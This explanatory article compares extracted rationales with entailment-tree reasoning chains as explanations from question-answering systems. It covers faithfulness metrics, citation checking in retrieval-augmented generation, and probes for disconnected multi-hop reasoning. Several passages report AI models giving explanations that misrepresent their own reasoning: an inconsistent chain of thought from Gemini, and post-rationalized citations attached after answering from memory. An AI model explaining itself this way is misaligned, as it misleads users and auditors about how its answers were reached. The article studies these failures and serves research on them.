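# Rationales and structured reasoning chains as explanations of question-answering systems

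## What an explanation of an answer contains and what it is for

A question-answering system is a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Many such systems also return an explanation. One common kind is the rationale, a piece of text, from a few words to a passage, that the system shows as evidence for its answer. Another is the reasoning chain, which states the steps from known facts to the answer, including which facts each step combines. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* and argued for the chain.

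The field uses the word "rationale" loosely. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) divide explanations into highlighted parts of the input, free text, and structured explanations such as chains of facts. "Extractive rationale" is an older name for the highlighted parts, but Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also calls free-text explanations rationales. The contrast between rationales and reasoning chains depends on the narrow sense, in which a rationale consists only of existing text.

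### Questions, hypotheses and premises

An answer can come from a text the system reads or from knowledge stored in a language model's parameters, the numerical values set by training. Researchers call these settings open-book and closed-book, a distinction that *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) makes in its review of earlier work. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared the two settings on nanochat, a family of language models. Every version answered more accurately when given a passage containing the answer, although the relative gain shrank as the models grew. An open-book system can quote its source text in an explanation, but a closed-book system is given only the question, so any further fact in its explanation has to come from the model.

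Some questions are lookup questions, whose answers appear in one place in a text. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) includes one that asks what the inventor Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on. The answer, Tesla's Colorado Springs experiments, is in one sentence of the accompanying paragraph, and pointing to that sentence explains the answer about as well as anything could.

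A multi-hop question requires the system to combine two or more facts. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, give the example of who was president of the United States in the year the Second World War began. One text says that the war began in 1939 and another that Franklin D. Roosevelt was president in 1939, and neither answers the question alone. They formally define a question *q* with answer *a* as multi-hop if some set of *k* > 1 contexts entails that *a* answers *q*. When *k* = 1, the task is ordinary question answering. Papers differ on what counts as a separate context. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop for each distinct document, however much the model takes from it, whereas Mavi and colleagues allow a context to be as small as a sentence. Whether a question is multi-hop therefore depends on the available texts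 as well as its wording. A single sentence naming Roosevelt as president at the outbreak of war would make the example a single-hop question, and Mavi and colleagues warn dataset builders to watch for such sentences.

Researchers often rewrite a question and its proposed answer as one declarative sentence, called the hypothesis, because a statement is easier to reason about. For example, "Is the sky blue?" with the answer "yes" becomes "The sky is blue." A premise is a statement that a reasoning step starts from. Premises entail a conclusion when a person would typically infer it from them, which is a looser standard than logical proof. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a shared test for language systems, requires only that a human reader would infer that the conclusion is "most likely true", and it assumes common background knowledge. When several such steps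 build on one another, they form an entailment tree, with known facts as leaves, intermediate conclusions as inner nodes and the hypothesis as root.

### A wrong answer shown in two ways

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) uses the question "Can a magnet attract a penny?" to demonstrate TeachMe, a system that supports its answers with short reasoning chains and lets a user correct them. The example assumes the penny is copper, so the right answer is no. At one point TeachMe answers yes and gives two premises. The table shows that chain next to a rationale for the same answer.

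| | Fragment | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes, a magnet can attract a penny. | Yes, a magnet can attract a penny. |
| Explanation | A penny is made of copper. | A penny is made of copper. A magnet can attract copper. |

The chain comes from the TeachMe paper. The fragment display is an invention for the sake of comparison, and no system produced it.

The copper sentence is true and relevant to the question. A user who knows that magnets do not attract copper will reject the answer in either display, but the fragment doesn't show them what went wrong. The system may have treated copper as a magnetic metal, or it may have found the right sentence and not used it. The chain includes a specific false statement, "A magnet can attract copper", that the user can point to. A user who is unsure about copper can look that claim up, whereas with the fragment they would first have to work out that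 the answer depends on it.

The sentence "A magnet can attract copper", shown alone, would expose the fault at once, but it could not serve as a rationale, because a rationale comes from a text and a sound science textbook contains no such sentence. The false premise is a model belief, which Dalvi Mishra and colleagues define as a statement the model answers "yes" to when asked whether it is true. TeachMe generates its premises, asks its own model whether each one is true, and discards any chain with a premise that fails. When the user marks the copper premise as false, the system changes its answer.

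Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also explain why a chain narrows the search for an error. If a wrong answer appears to follow from the system's beliefs, either one of those beliefs is false or the entailment does not hold, so the user has only a few places to look. The researchers concede that their "proofs" lack the guarantees of formal deduction, and exceptions remain possible when the premises make a conclusion only most likely true.

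### The claim for chains, and three purposes

Dalvi and colleagues made the general case for showing a system's reasoning a year before TeachMe, in the paper that introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of expert-written entailment trees. They wrote that explanation systems were good at supplying a sentence or two of evidence but "rarely explain the chain of reasoning from what is known to the answer". Without that chain, a person finds it hard to understand a response fully or to find the source of an error. They argued that showing the chain would create new opportunities to understand a system, debug it, and teach it by correcting its mistakes. They were concerned with questions that require inference, and they noted that existing ways of showing evidence mainly served lookup questions.

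That is a claim about what people could do with an explanation, and the 2021 paper does not test it on people. Its experiments measure how closely machine-written trees match the experts' trees. Testing the claim requires first establishing what people want from an explanation, which depends on who receives it. Wiegreffe and Marasović quote a definition of explaining that includes the recipient, in which "*someone* explains *something* to *someone*".

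A user may only want to decide whether to accept an answer. A developer who knows the answer is wrong wants to find the fault. An auditor may care little about any single answer and want to understand how the model works well enough to predict its behavior. In the penny case, the user rejects "yes", the developer traces the error to the belief about copper, and the auditor predicts that the uncorrected system will also answer that a magnet will pick up a copper pan.

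Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a similar division by examining 32 studies that measured how well people understood a model with the help of explanations. Every measure concerned one of three things: the correct answer *f(X)* for an input *X*, the model's answer *g(X)*, or the model's error, which is whether *f(X)* and *g(X)* differ. Deciding whether to accept an answer means judging the error, and learning how the model works means understanding *g*. Their scheme does not cover locating a fault, because the error variable shows only whether an answer is wrong, not where the mistake occurred.

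Their main theoretical result is that any explanation computed from the model alone can improve a person's understanding of what the model will answer. It cannot improve their understanding of the correct answer, or of the model's errors, unless one assumes that the person has some relevant knowledge of the task. The penny chain, for example, omits the fact that magnets do not attract copper, so the user has to supply it.

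### Four properties that can come apart

Two properties of a good explanation concern the argument itself. Its premises should be true and its steps should be valid, meaning that each step's conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. The penny chain has a valid step but a false premise, since magnets would attract a copper penny if they attracted copper. Dalvi and colleagues report the reverse case, an invalid step from true premises. Asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, their model selected the correct facts that one person is in the dark room and another is looking into it, but concluded that the person outside can see the person inside.

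Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two further properties. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They warn that many authors confuse the two. The danger is clearest with post-hoc explanations, which a system produces after the answer is fixed. A text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce very convincing ones, but there is no guarantee that they are related to the model's decision.

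*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how plausible an apparently unfaithful explanation can be. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In its chain of thought, the free-text reasoning that a language model produces before its answer, the model compared the hemispheres and correctly concluded that the river does not. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it should have answered yes. In the response the paper shows, it instead answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The model answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but no single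 rule produces both. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the inconsistency is in the model's behaviour, and that they have not ruled out that the changed wording led the model to recall different facts.

The converse, an explanation that is true to the model but that no person would accept, is harder to demonstrate, but Feng and colleagues come close. They deleted words from questions one at a time, the least important first, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The question about Tesla and Astor's money shrank to the single word "did". With the paragraph unchanged, the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered questions shortened in this way, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from about 81 to 32. Feng and colleagues treat this as a defect of overconfident models, so calling "did" a faithful account of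 the model's reasoning would go too far, but the result does show that what is enough for a model can look like nonsense to a person.

Which of the four properties matter depends on what the explanation is for. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer can use an unfaithful chain if its premises are true and its steps are valid, because a sound argument supports its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion another way. Faithfulness matters more for finding faults in the model, because a false premise in an unfaithful chain is a mistake in the text of the explanation, and correcting it may not change the model. An unfaithful explanation also misleads readers who trust it to show how the model works.

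An explanation that serves one purpose may still lack the property that another purpose requires. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and distrust those with highlighted punctuation. They would make better decisions, yet the highlights would misrepresent the model's reasoning every time. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps users do what they set out to do, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. The terms used to describe TeachMe can be confusing here. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues call an explanation "truthful" when it reflects the system's own beliefs and "faithful" when the answer follows from those beliefs, so by their usage the chain with the false copper premise is truthful.

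In 2021, Dalvi and colleagues deliberately did not address how useful explanations are to users. They distinguished the derivation, which is the line of reasoning from evidence to answer, from the pragmatics of choosing which parts of it to show a user. They studied only the derivation, whose correctness they could score more objectively. This distinction complicates the contrast between fragments and chains, because a system that has worked out a complete derivation might still show only one line of it. For the penny question, the most helpful single line would be the false one about copper. Dalvi and colleagues also trained a variant that explains one step at a time and lets the user choose which premise to expand next. A short explanation can therefore have a whole chain behind it, and their complaint is about fragments taken straight from a source text without a derivation.

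## Rationales: how a supporting fragment is selected and scored

An extracted fragment repeats its source word for word, so a reader or a simple text search can confirm that the source contains it. It also saves reading. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports that in MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages, the sentences that people marked as evidence average 70 words out of 322. Producing a fragment usually takes little computation, because the system copies text instead of composing it. What a reader can learn about the model from a fragment depends on how the system chose it.

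### Importance scores and a cut-off

The most common approach starts with a model that has already read the whole text and answered the question. A scoring method scores each word by how strongly it influenced the answer, and the system displays the highest-scoring words. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes two main families of scoring method. A perturbation method deletes a word, runs the model again and uses the drop in the answer's probability as the word's score, so a 300-word passage needs about 300 extra runs. A gradient method calculates how sensitive the probability is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word, which can take as little as one extra pass through the model. Some researchers instead use attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each word.

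The scores become a rationale only when someone sets a cut-off, typically the top *k* percent of words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that combines seven datasets with human-marked evidence, sets the cut-off at the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This makes the display readable, but the developer chooses the boundary, and it need not correspond to anything in the model.

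Evidence that matters only in combination is a problem for such rankings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from credit scoring. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the heavy use, so the top two reasons are late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the heavy use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the top two reasons. With a multi-hop question, two sentences that support the answer only together might likewise each rank below a sentence that supports it weakly alone.

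Single words also lose their context. Brinner and Zarrieß point out in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) that "good" affects a prediction differently when "not" comes before it, so a rationale should include the surrounding words. Their method, MaRC, first published in 2023, chooses all the words at once. It gives every word a weight between 0 and 1 and replaces low-weight words with meaningless filler. It then adjusts the weights until the kept words strongly indicate the answer and the removed words do not. Further terms in the calculation keep the selection small and push neighbouring words towards similar weights, so the result consists of phrases.

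Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. The phrases MaRC selected matched human highlights better than those of any other method they compared, but its score for matching whole phrases was only 0.163 out of 1, against 0.125 for the runner-up. A single rationale could take two to three minutes to compute, even for BERT, a small language model by current standards, so fragments are not always quick to produce.

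### A selector that hides the rest of the text

The methods described so far explain a model that has read the full text, so the displayed words may not be the ones that mattered. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) reduces this doubt by splitting the system into two components. The generator reads the full text and selects words, and the encoder makes its prediction from those words alone. Training uses no examples of good rationales. It rewards accurate predictions and applies penalties that favour short, coherent fragments.

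*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) writes the selection as a list *z* with one entry per word, 1 for a selected word and 0 for a hidden one. For a text of *L* words, the penalty is

Ω(*z*) = λ₁ · max(0, |*z*|/*L* − *d*) + λ₂ · Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁| / (*L* − 1)

where |*z*| is the number of selected words, *d* is the fraction that the designer allows, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each part. Suppose the generator selects 6 words from the middle of a 20-word text and *d* is 0.2. The length term is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 whichever words it picks. The other term counts switches between selected and hidden words. If the six words form one phrase there are two switches, for a value of 2/19, or about 0.11. If all six stand apart there are twelve, for about 0.63.

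Training such a system is difficult because each word is either selected or not, with nothing in between. The usual solution is to sample many selections and reinforce those that lead to good predictions, but the selection process can degenerate. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the design on MultiRC without human highlights, its rationales had no overlap with the human ones. The system still scored 0.648 on the questions, almost the same as the 0.655 it reached when trained with highlights, so the failure could not be detected from its answers.

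DeYoung and colleagues regard rationales of this kind as inherently faithful, provided the two components are independent, because researchers know exactly which words the predictor used. A generator trained jointly with its predictor processes the whole text, so it could in principle determine an answer and then select words that signal it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* avoids joint training. Importance scores from an ordinary model serve as labels for training an extractor, and a separate model then learns to predict from the extracted text. Even so, this guarantees only which text the predictor received, not how it used that text. Chan and colleagues note that these pipelines are typically less accurate than ordinary models because the predictor never receives the full input.

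### Learning from human highlights

A developer who has human highlights can train the extractor on them directly. MultiRC's annotators marked the sentences needed for each question, and HotpotQA, a widely used set of multi-hop questions, also comes with supporting sentences marked. In one of the pipelines DeYoung and colleagues tested, one BERT model learned to recognize the marked sentences and a second learned to answer from them.

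The pipeline's word overlap with human highlights, scored from 0 to 1, varied widely between datasets. It was 0.41 on MultiRC but only 0.13 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. Text length can't fully explain the difference. BoolQ's texts are more than ten times as long as MultiRC's, but the pipeline scored 0.47 on medical articles that are longer still.

Chan and colleagues' UNIREX trains the extractor and the answering model together to minimize a weighted sum of three losses, which penalize wrong answers, unfaithful rationales and rationales that differ from human highlights. On five datasets, its best version beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a measure that combines all three goals. Because the faithfulness loss also changes the answering model, part of the gain may come from that model learning to depend on the extracted words. This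 is useful in a new system, but it doesn't help an auditor explain an existing one.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER introduced two standard measures of faithfulness for rationales. Both compare the model's confidence in its answer *y* on the full text *x* with its confidence on an altered text. If *r* is the rationale, then

sufficiency = *p*(*y*|*x*) − *p*(*y*|*r*)

comprehensiveness = *p*(*y*|*x*) − *p*(*y*|*x* without *r*)

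A faithful rationale should have a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. The naming is awkward, since a low sufficiency score means that the rationale is sufficient.

For the earlier question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 when given the whole paragraph, 0.85 when given only the highlighted sentence, and 0.30 when given the paragraph without that sentence. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

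The 0.05 means that the model is almost as confident with the sentence alone as with the whole paragraph. The model may still not have relied on that sentence when it had the whole paragraph, because another sentence might have served equally well. The 0.60 is better evidence of reliance, since deleting the sentence removes most of the model's confidence. But some of that drop may come from the deletion itself, which can produce passages unlike anything in the model's training data. Shanklin and colleagues cite several studies showing that this can distort the scores. A low comprehensiveness score would also be ambiguous, because the paragraph might repeat the same evidence elsewhere.

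Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't measure whether the answer is correct or how the model got from the fragment to the answer. A model can find the right facts without combining them. Both measures also favour long fragments. A rationale consisting of the entire paragraph would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 and probably high comprehensiveness too.

Very short fragments can score well even when no person could use them. Feng and colleagues reduced the Tesla question to one word, "did", and the model's confidence rose by 0.13. Treating the question as the text and "did" as the rationale gives a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than a perfect score of 0.

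Carton and colleagues proposed a correction for the probability the model gives its answer with no text. Suppose that probability is 0.20 in the Tesla example. The full paragraph then adds 0.70 and the highlighted sentence alone adds 0.65, so the normalized sufficiency is 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93 out of 1, where higher is better. If the model had started at 0.80, the paragraph would have added 0.10 and the sentence 0.05, for a score of 0.50.

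The problem occurred in a model trained to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The model classified comments as harmless by default, so an empty rationale for one friendly comment scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency before the correction.

### Human highlights as a standard

A rationale can also be scored by how closely it matches the words a person highlighted. Suppose a person highlights ten words and a system highlights eight, with seven in common. They highlight eleven different words in total, so the intersection over union is 7/11, or 0.64. DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match. They also calculate an F1 score, which combines the share of the system's words that the person chose (7/8) with the share of the person's words that the system found (7/10). In this example, the F1 score is 0.78.

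Such agreement is a rough measure of plausibility, because people are likely to be convinced by evidence they would have picked themselves. It does not establish faithfulness, and DeYoung and colleagues' results show how much the two can differ. The table compares ways of scoring words for a single model on MultiRC. LIME is a perturbation method that fits a simple model to the original model's answers on many altered copies of a text.

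| Scoring method | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with human judgments, but deleting its highest-ranked words reduced the model's confidence barely more than deleting random words did. LIME agreed less with human judgments but was much better at finding the words the model depended on.

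Carton and colleagues instead applied the measures of faithfulness to human highlights from six datasets, using four kinds of model, and the scores were often poor. In five of the six datasets, the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forests.

A poor sufficiency score could result from a flaw in the highlight or in the model. In one case, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the annotator had not highlighted the album's title, so the fragment was incomplete. In another, the text described a man who sits on a couch, and the claim was that he was lying down. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which is enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model had not learned that the two words conflict. The highlight's sufficiency score was close to 0, where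 1 is best.

Rationales with similar sufficiency scores can also have opposite effects on accuracy. On MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85 for RoBERTa, again on the scale where higher is better, and the model answered more accurately when it read only the rationales. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of movie-review snippets, sufficiency was almost identical but accuracy fell. This can happen because sufficiency measures how well a fragment preserves the model's original answer. If the model answers wrongly from the full text but correctly from the fragment, the change lowers the fragment's score.

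Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the human rationales and rescored them. For MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly while comprehensiveness fell slowly, which suggests that the highlighted sentences depend on one another. Removing part of the evidence from the rationale hurt the prediction, and returning that part to the surrounding text helped little without the rest. An extractor that finds one of two necessary sentences may therefore have found much less than half of what the model needs.

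### When the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two rationales in opposite orders. For the earlier question about who was president when the Second World War began, a text might contain two sentences that name Roosevelt as president in 1939, others that name presidents for other years, and only one that gives 1939 as the year the war began. A single Roosevelt sentence is a sufficient rationale, because a model that reads nothing else will probably answer "Roosevelt", but it is not comprehensive, because deleting it leaves the other Roosevelt sentence in place. The sentence about the war names no president, so it is not sufficient, but it is comprehensive, because without it the model cannot tell from the text which year matters.

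Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is correct in general, because a highlight can mean either "the answer depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the answer". Which meaning applies has to be decided from the purpose of the explanation. A user checking an answer needs words that are enough to support it, while a developer tracing a mistake has more use for the words on which the mistake depended.

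An expert may not find a rationale useful even if it scores well. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They extracted rationales with MaRC and with ISR, a method that tries several scoring techniques on each text and keeps whichever selection affects the prediction most. MaRC had the best normalized scores of any method they tested, 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selection.

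A legal expert then judged the rationales for ten cases on whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to establish it. MaRC's rationales met neither criterion in seven cases, and ISR's in nine. Many were broken phrases such as "stated that, based", or stray dates and section numbers. A second expert had marked the evidence by hand, choosing whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages. These totaled 3,959 words by the researchers' count, compared with 5,183 for MaRC's selections, and the judging expert found them far more sufficient.

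The study was small, with ten cases and one judge, who saw the fragments without the surrounding text that a highlighted document would have supplied. It is also unclear whether the model based its predictions on legally meaningless cues or the extraction methods cut meaningful passages in the wrong places. The automatic measures didn't help in choosing a method either. MaRC had better normalized scores than ISR, but ISR did better in a further test, in which Namazov and colleagues deleted the selected words and retrained the model.

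### Passages cited beside an answer

Many current systems give their evidence as citations. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes an answer and may cite them. A cited passage is a rationale on a larger scale, and we can again ask whether it supports the answer and whether the model used it.

Researchers usually check support with an entailment classifier, which judges whether the cited document implies the statement. Citation precision is the share of citations that pass, and citation recall is the share of all statements that have an accurate citation. These averages can hide whether the part of the answer that matters most to the user is supported. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, discuss an answer to a question about how long Gabby,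 a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer has five citations attached to the title and the word "novel", but none to "three months", the only part that answers the question.

Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. These post-hoc citations fail the causal condition even when they are accurate. Other systems have the model write citations as part of the answer. Those citations may reflect the documents the model used, but this is not guaranteed.

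The risk is that the model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees, which the researchers call post-rationalization. A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and cite a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it. A model that already knows the answer may also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Checking whether the cited document supports the answer would catch the nightlife citation, but not a post-rationalized citation to a document that does support the answer.

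In Wallat and colleagues' experiments, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. This was the highest rate they observed, not a typical one, but it is high enough to make a correct citation weak evidence of where an answer came from. This doesn't affect a user who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany, because the cited document still confirms it. The problem is greater in law and medicine, which the researchers single out, because documents there are complex and it can take expertise to tell whether a passage supports the answer. A reader without that expertise may trust an answer because it appears to come from the source, when the model may have produced it from memory.

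## Why the right fragment does not reveal the reasoning

A citation may support an answer without having played any part in producing it. Even if a fragment supports the answer and the model relied on it, the reader learns only what evidence the model used, not how the model got from that evidence to the answer. This is the main argument for showing a reasoning chain instead.

### The argument and its scope

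The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fragment consists of source text and identifies the evidence for an answer.
2. An inference from that evidence also depends on premises that the fragment leaves out, and on the way the facts combine.
3. Different missing premises, or different ways of combining the facts, can lead from the same fragment to the same answer.
4. Therefore, a reader cannot learn from the fragment which of them the model used.

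A rationale, by definition, contains only source text. EntailmentBank provides some evidence that such a fragment can leave out premises the reasoning needs. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from their expert-written trees and found that about a third apply a subject-specific rule. One such rule is that species with similar characteristics may share a common ancestor. Since rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics, they might share an ancestor. A system that highlighted only the sentence about rhinoceroses and horses would leave out the rule.

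Sometimes the missing premise is not in any text the system could highlight. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of four-step questions, includes one about a political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The party was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-member committees that seven people can form. The playwright is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, N is 35, and the party is Fine Gael. A system could highlight a sentence that gives Fine Gael's founding year, but the 35 comes from a calculation, and there is no reason for an article on Irish politics to include it.

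Facts can also combine in more than one way. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, use a question about which country gained independence when the Cold War began. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. A model can take the year from the first passage and look for a country that became independent then. It can also ignore the year, answer "India" from the only passage that mentions a country gaining independence, and separately pick out the only passage that mentions the Cold War. The answer and the highlighted passages are the same in both cases.

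Trivedi and colleagues call the second method disconnected reasoning. It gives the right answer here by luck. If the text also mentioned that Ghana became independent in 1957, the model would have no basis for choosing between the two countries.

This argument applies only to questions whose answers require an inference. Many questions need only one sentence, such as the question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, where the fragment leaves almost nothing to combine. Dalvi and colleagues accept the same limit.

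It is harder to say which questions fall within the limit, because a model may not need multiple hops to answer a question that people wrote as multi-hop. Trivedi and colleagues cite two 2019 studies, by Min and colleagues and by Chen and Durrett, in which models that processed each paragraph or sentence independently still found many answers in HotpotQA. They also trained XLNet, a large language model of the time, to read one paragraph at a time. Its answer F1, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 67.4 out of 100, compared with 71.9 for the ordinary version that read all the paragraphs together.

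Explaining the answers to those questions still takes more than a lookup. A model may find "India" from one passage, but a person who wants to know why India is correct needs both passages and the matching year. The argument therefore applies wherever the justification needs several facts, even if a model can answer with fewer.

### Running the model on half the evidence

The 2019 studies showed that a model could score well without combining facts, but not how much ordinary models, which read everything at once, depended on combining them. Trivedi and colleagues designed a probe to estimate this for any model, using datasets in which people have marked the supporting facts.

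Each HotpotQA question in the experiments comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the supporting facts. The probe runs the model twice, leaving out one of these two paragraphs each time, so the model never has both facts together. The other eight paragraphs remain in both runs. In the Cold War example, one run leaves out the paragraph about India and the other the paragraph about the Cold War.

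Each run produces an answer with a confidence score and a list of the paragraphs that the model labels as supporting evidence. The researchers combine the two outputs with a deliberately trivial rule, keeping the answer with the higher score and taking the union of the two lists. Suppose the run without the India paragraph produces "Korea" with a score of 0.3 and lists the Cold War paragraph, while the other run produces "India" with a score of 0.8 and lists the India paragraph. The combined output is "India" with both paragraphs, which is exactly right even though neither run influenced the other.

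A question with *n* supporting facts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits into two groups, which is three for three facts and seven for four. The probe tries every split and counts the best result, because a model might properly connect two facts out of three and find the third separately. Only a split that keeps the connected pair together would reveal this.

In the last step, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of two scores for each question, the model's score on the full text and its combined score from the split runs. The score attributed to disconnected reasoning therefore never exceeds the model's score on the full text. The table shows the calculation for three invented questions.

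| Question | Score on the full text | Combined score from the split runs | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | | 1.5 |

Here the model earns 2.5 points, of which disconnected reasoning could account for 1.5. The probe attributes the remaining 1.0 to combining facts.

On HotpotQA, the split runs could account for 54.4 of XLNet's 71.9 answer F1 points, leaving only 17.5 that it earned by combining facts. A much simpler and older neural network earned roughly as many points by combining facts, although its total was only 60.2, so nearly all of XLNet's advantage was in points that did not require both facts together. Because the split inputs differ from anything in the models' training, the researchers repeated the test after briefly training the models on 1% and 5% of the split examples, and the results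 barely changed.

The probe is also relevant to rationales because it tests whether a model can find the right evidence without connecting the pieces. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the split inputs, it identified supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. A model can therefore achieve much of its agreement with human-marked evidence by looking for each piece separately.

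*Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) applied the probe to four models, including two graph networks designed to capture relations between paragraphs. The four models scored 71.7 to 76.2 on the original questions and 44.5 to 50.3 on the split ones. The graph networks kept about the same share of their scores as the other two models, so a design meant to connect facts did not prevent the shortcut.

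Guo and colleagues also describe how a model can identify evidence by elimination. In one of their examples, the question is until when someone served in the U.S. Senate. If none of the other paragraphs contains a range of dates, a model can correctly highlight the remaining paragraph as the evidence without having processed what it says.

### Removing a fact that the answer needs

A model that connects facts should detect when one is missing. In the Cold War example, a disconnected model still answers "India" after the Cold War paragraph is removed, because it never used that paragraph to find the answer. If it has to select a second piece of evidence, it may choose a passage about another war that started in 1950. A model that compares the dates would find that 1950 does not match 1947 and that the text no longer answers the question.

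Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a harder test by making three versions of each question. Two versions each lack one of the two supporting paragraphs. The third has both but lacks an irrelevant paragraph, so all three contain the same number of paragraphs. The model must decide whether each version contains enough information, and it receives credit for its answer only if all three decisions are correct.

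This change lowered the answer F1 that a model could reach through disconnected reasoning by 19 points. XLNet, trained specifically to exploit the split inputs, reached 59.8 on the original dataset but only 40.7 on the new version. These scores measure how far a model can get without connecting the facts, so the drop means that the test improved, not that ordinary accuracy fell.

Another paragraph might supply the missing fact, which would make "not enough information" the wrong label. The researchers asked people to check one randomly chosen irrelevant paragraph for each of 115 questions, and only two of these paragraphs could replace a supporting one. They estimated that such substitutes would lower a person's score for exactly correct answers by about 6 points, while the drop they observed in models was about 18 points.

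The remaining 40.7 points show that the shortcut still partly works. A model can check separately for a passage about the Cold War and one about independence, and classify the information as sufficient if it finds both. It would often be right without comparing the years.

### From split inputs to the full text

How a model behaves with half the evidence may not show how it behaves with all of it. XLNet might match the years when it has both passages, but fall back on the only country with a date of independence when one is missing. The probe would then count the question as open to disconnected reasoning, even though the model had connected the facts when given the full text. Trivedi and colleagues similarly concede that, in their sufficiency test, a model may behave differently with partial text.

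The probe can also misclassify knowledge as a shortcut. If a model already knows that the Cold War began in 1947, it can combine that knowledge with the India passage and reach the answer by a valid inference. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their probe unfairly penalizes such a model. The probe can also miss bad reasoning, because it tests only for disconnected reasoning, and some of the 17.5 points may come from other kinds of bad reasoning.

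The 54.4 points are therefore better read as the part of XLNet's score that did not require connecting the facts than as a measurement of how XLNet reasoned. The argument against fragments requires only that the model could have produced the same answer and evidence without connecting the facts, and the split runs show that it often could.

### Shortcuts in current models

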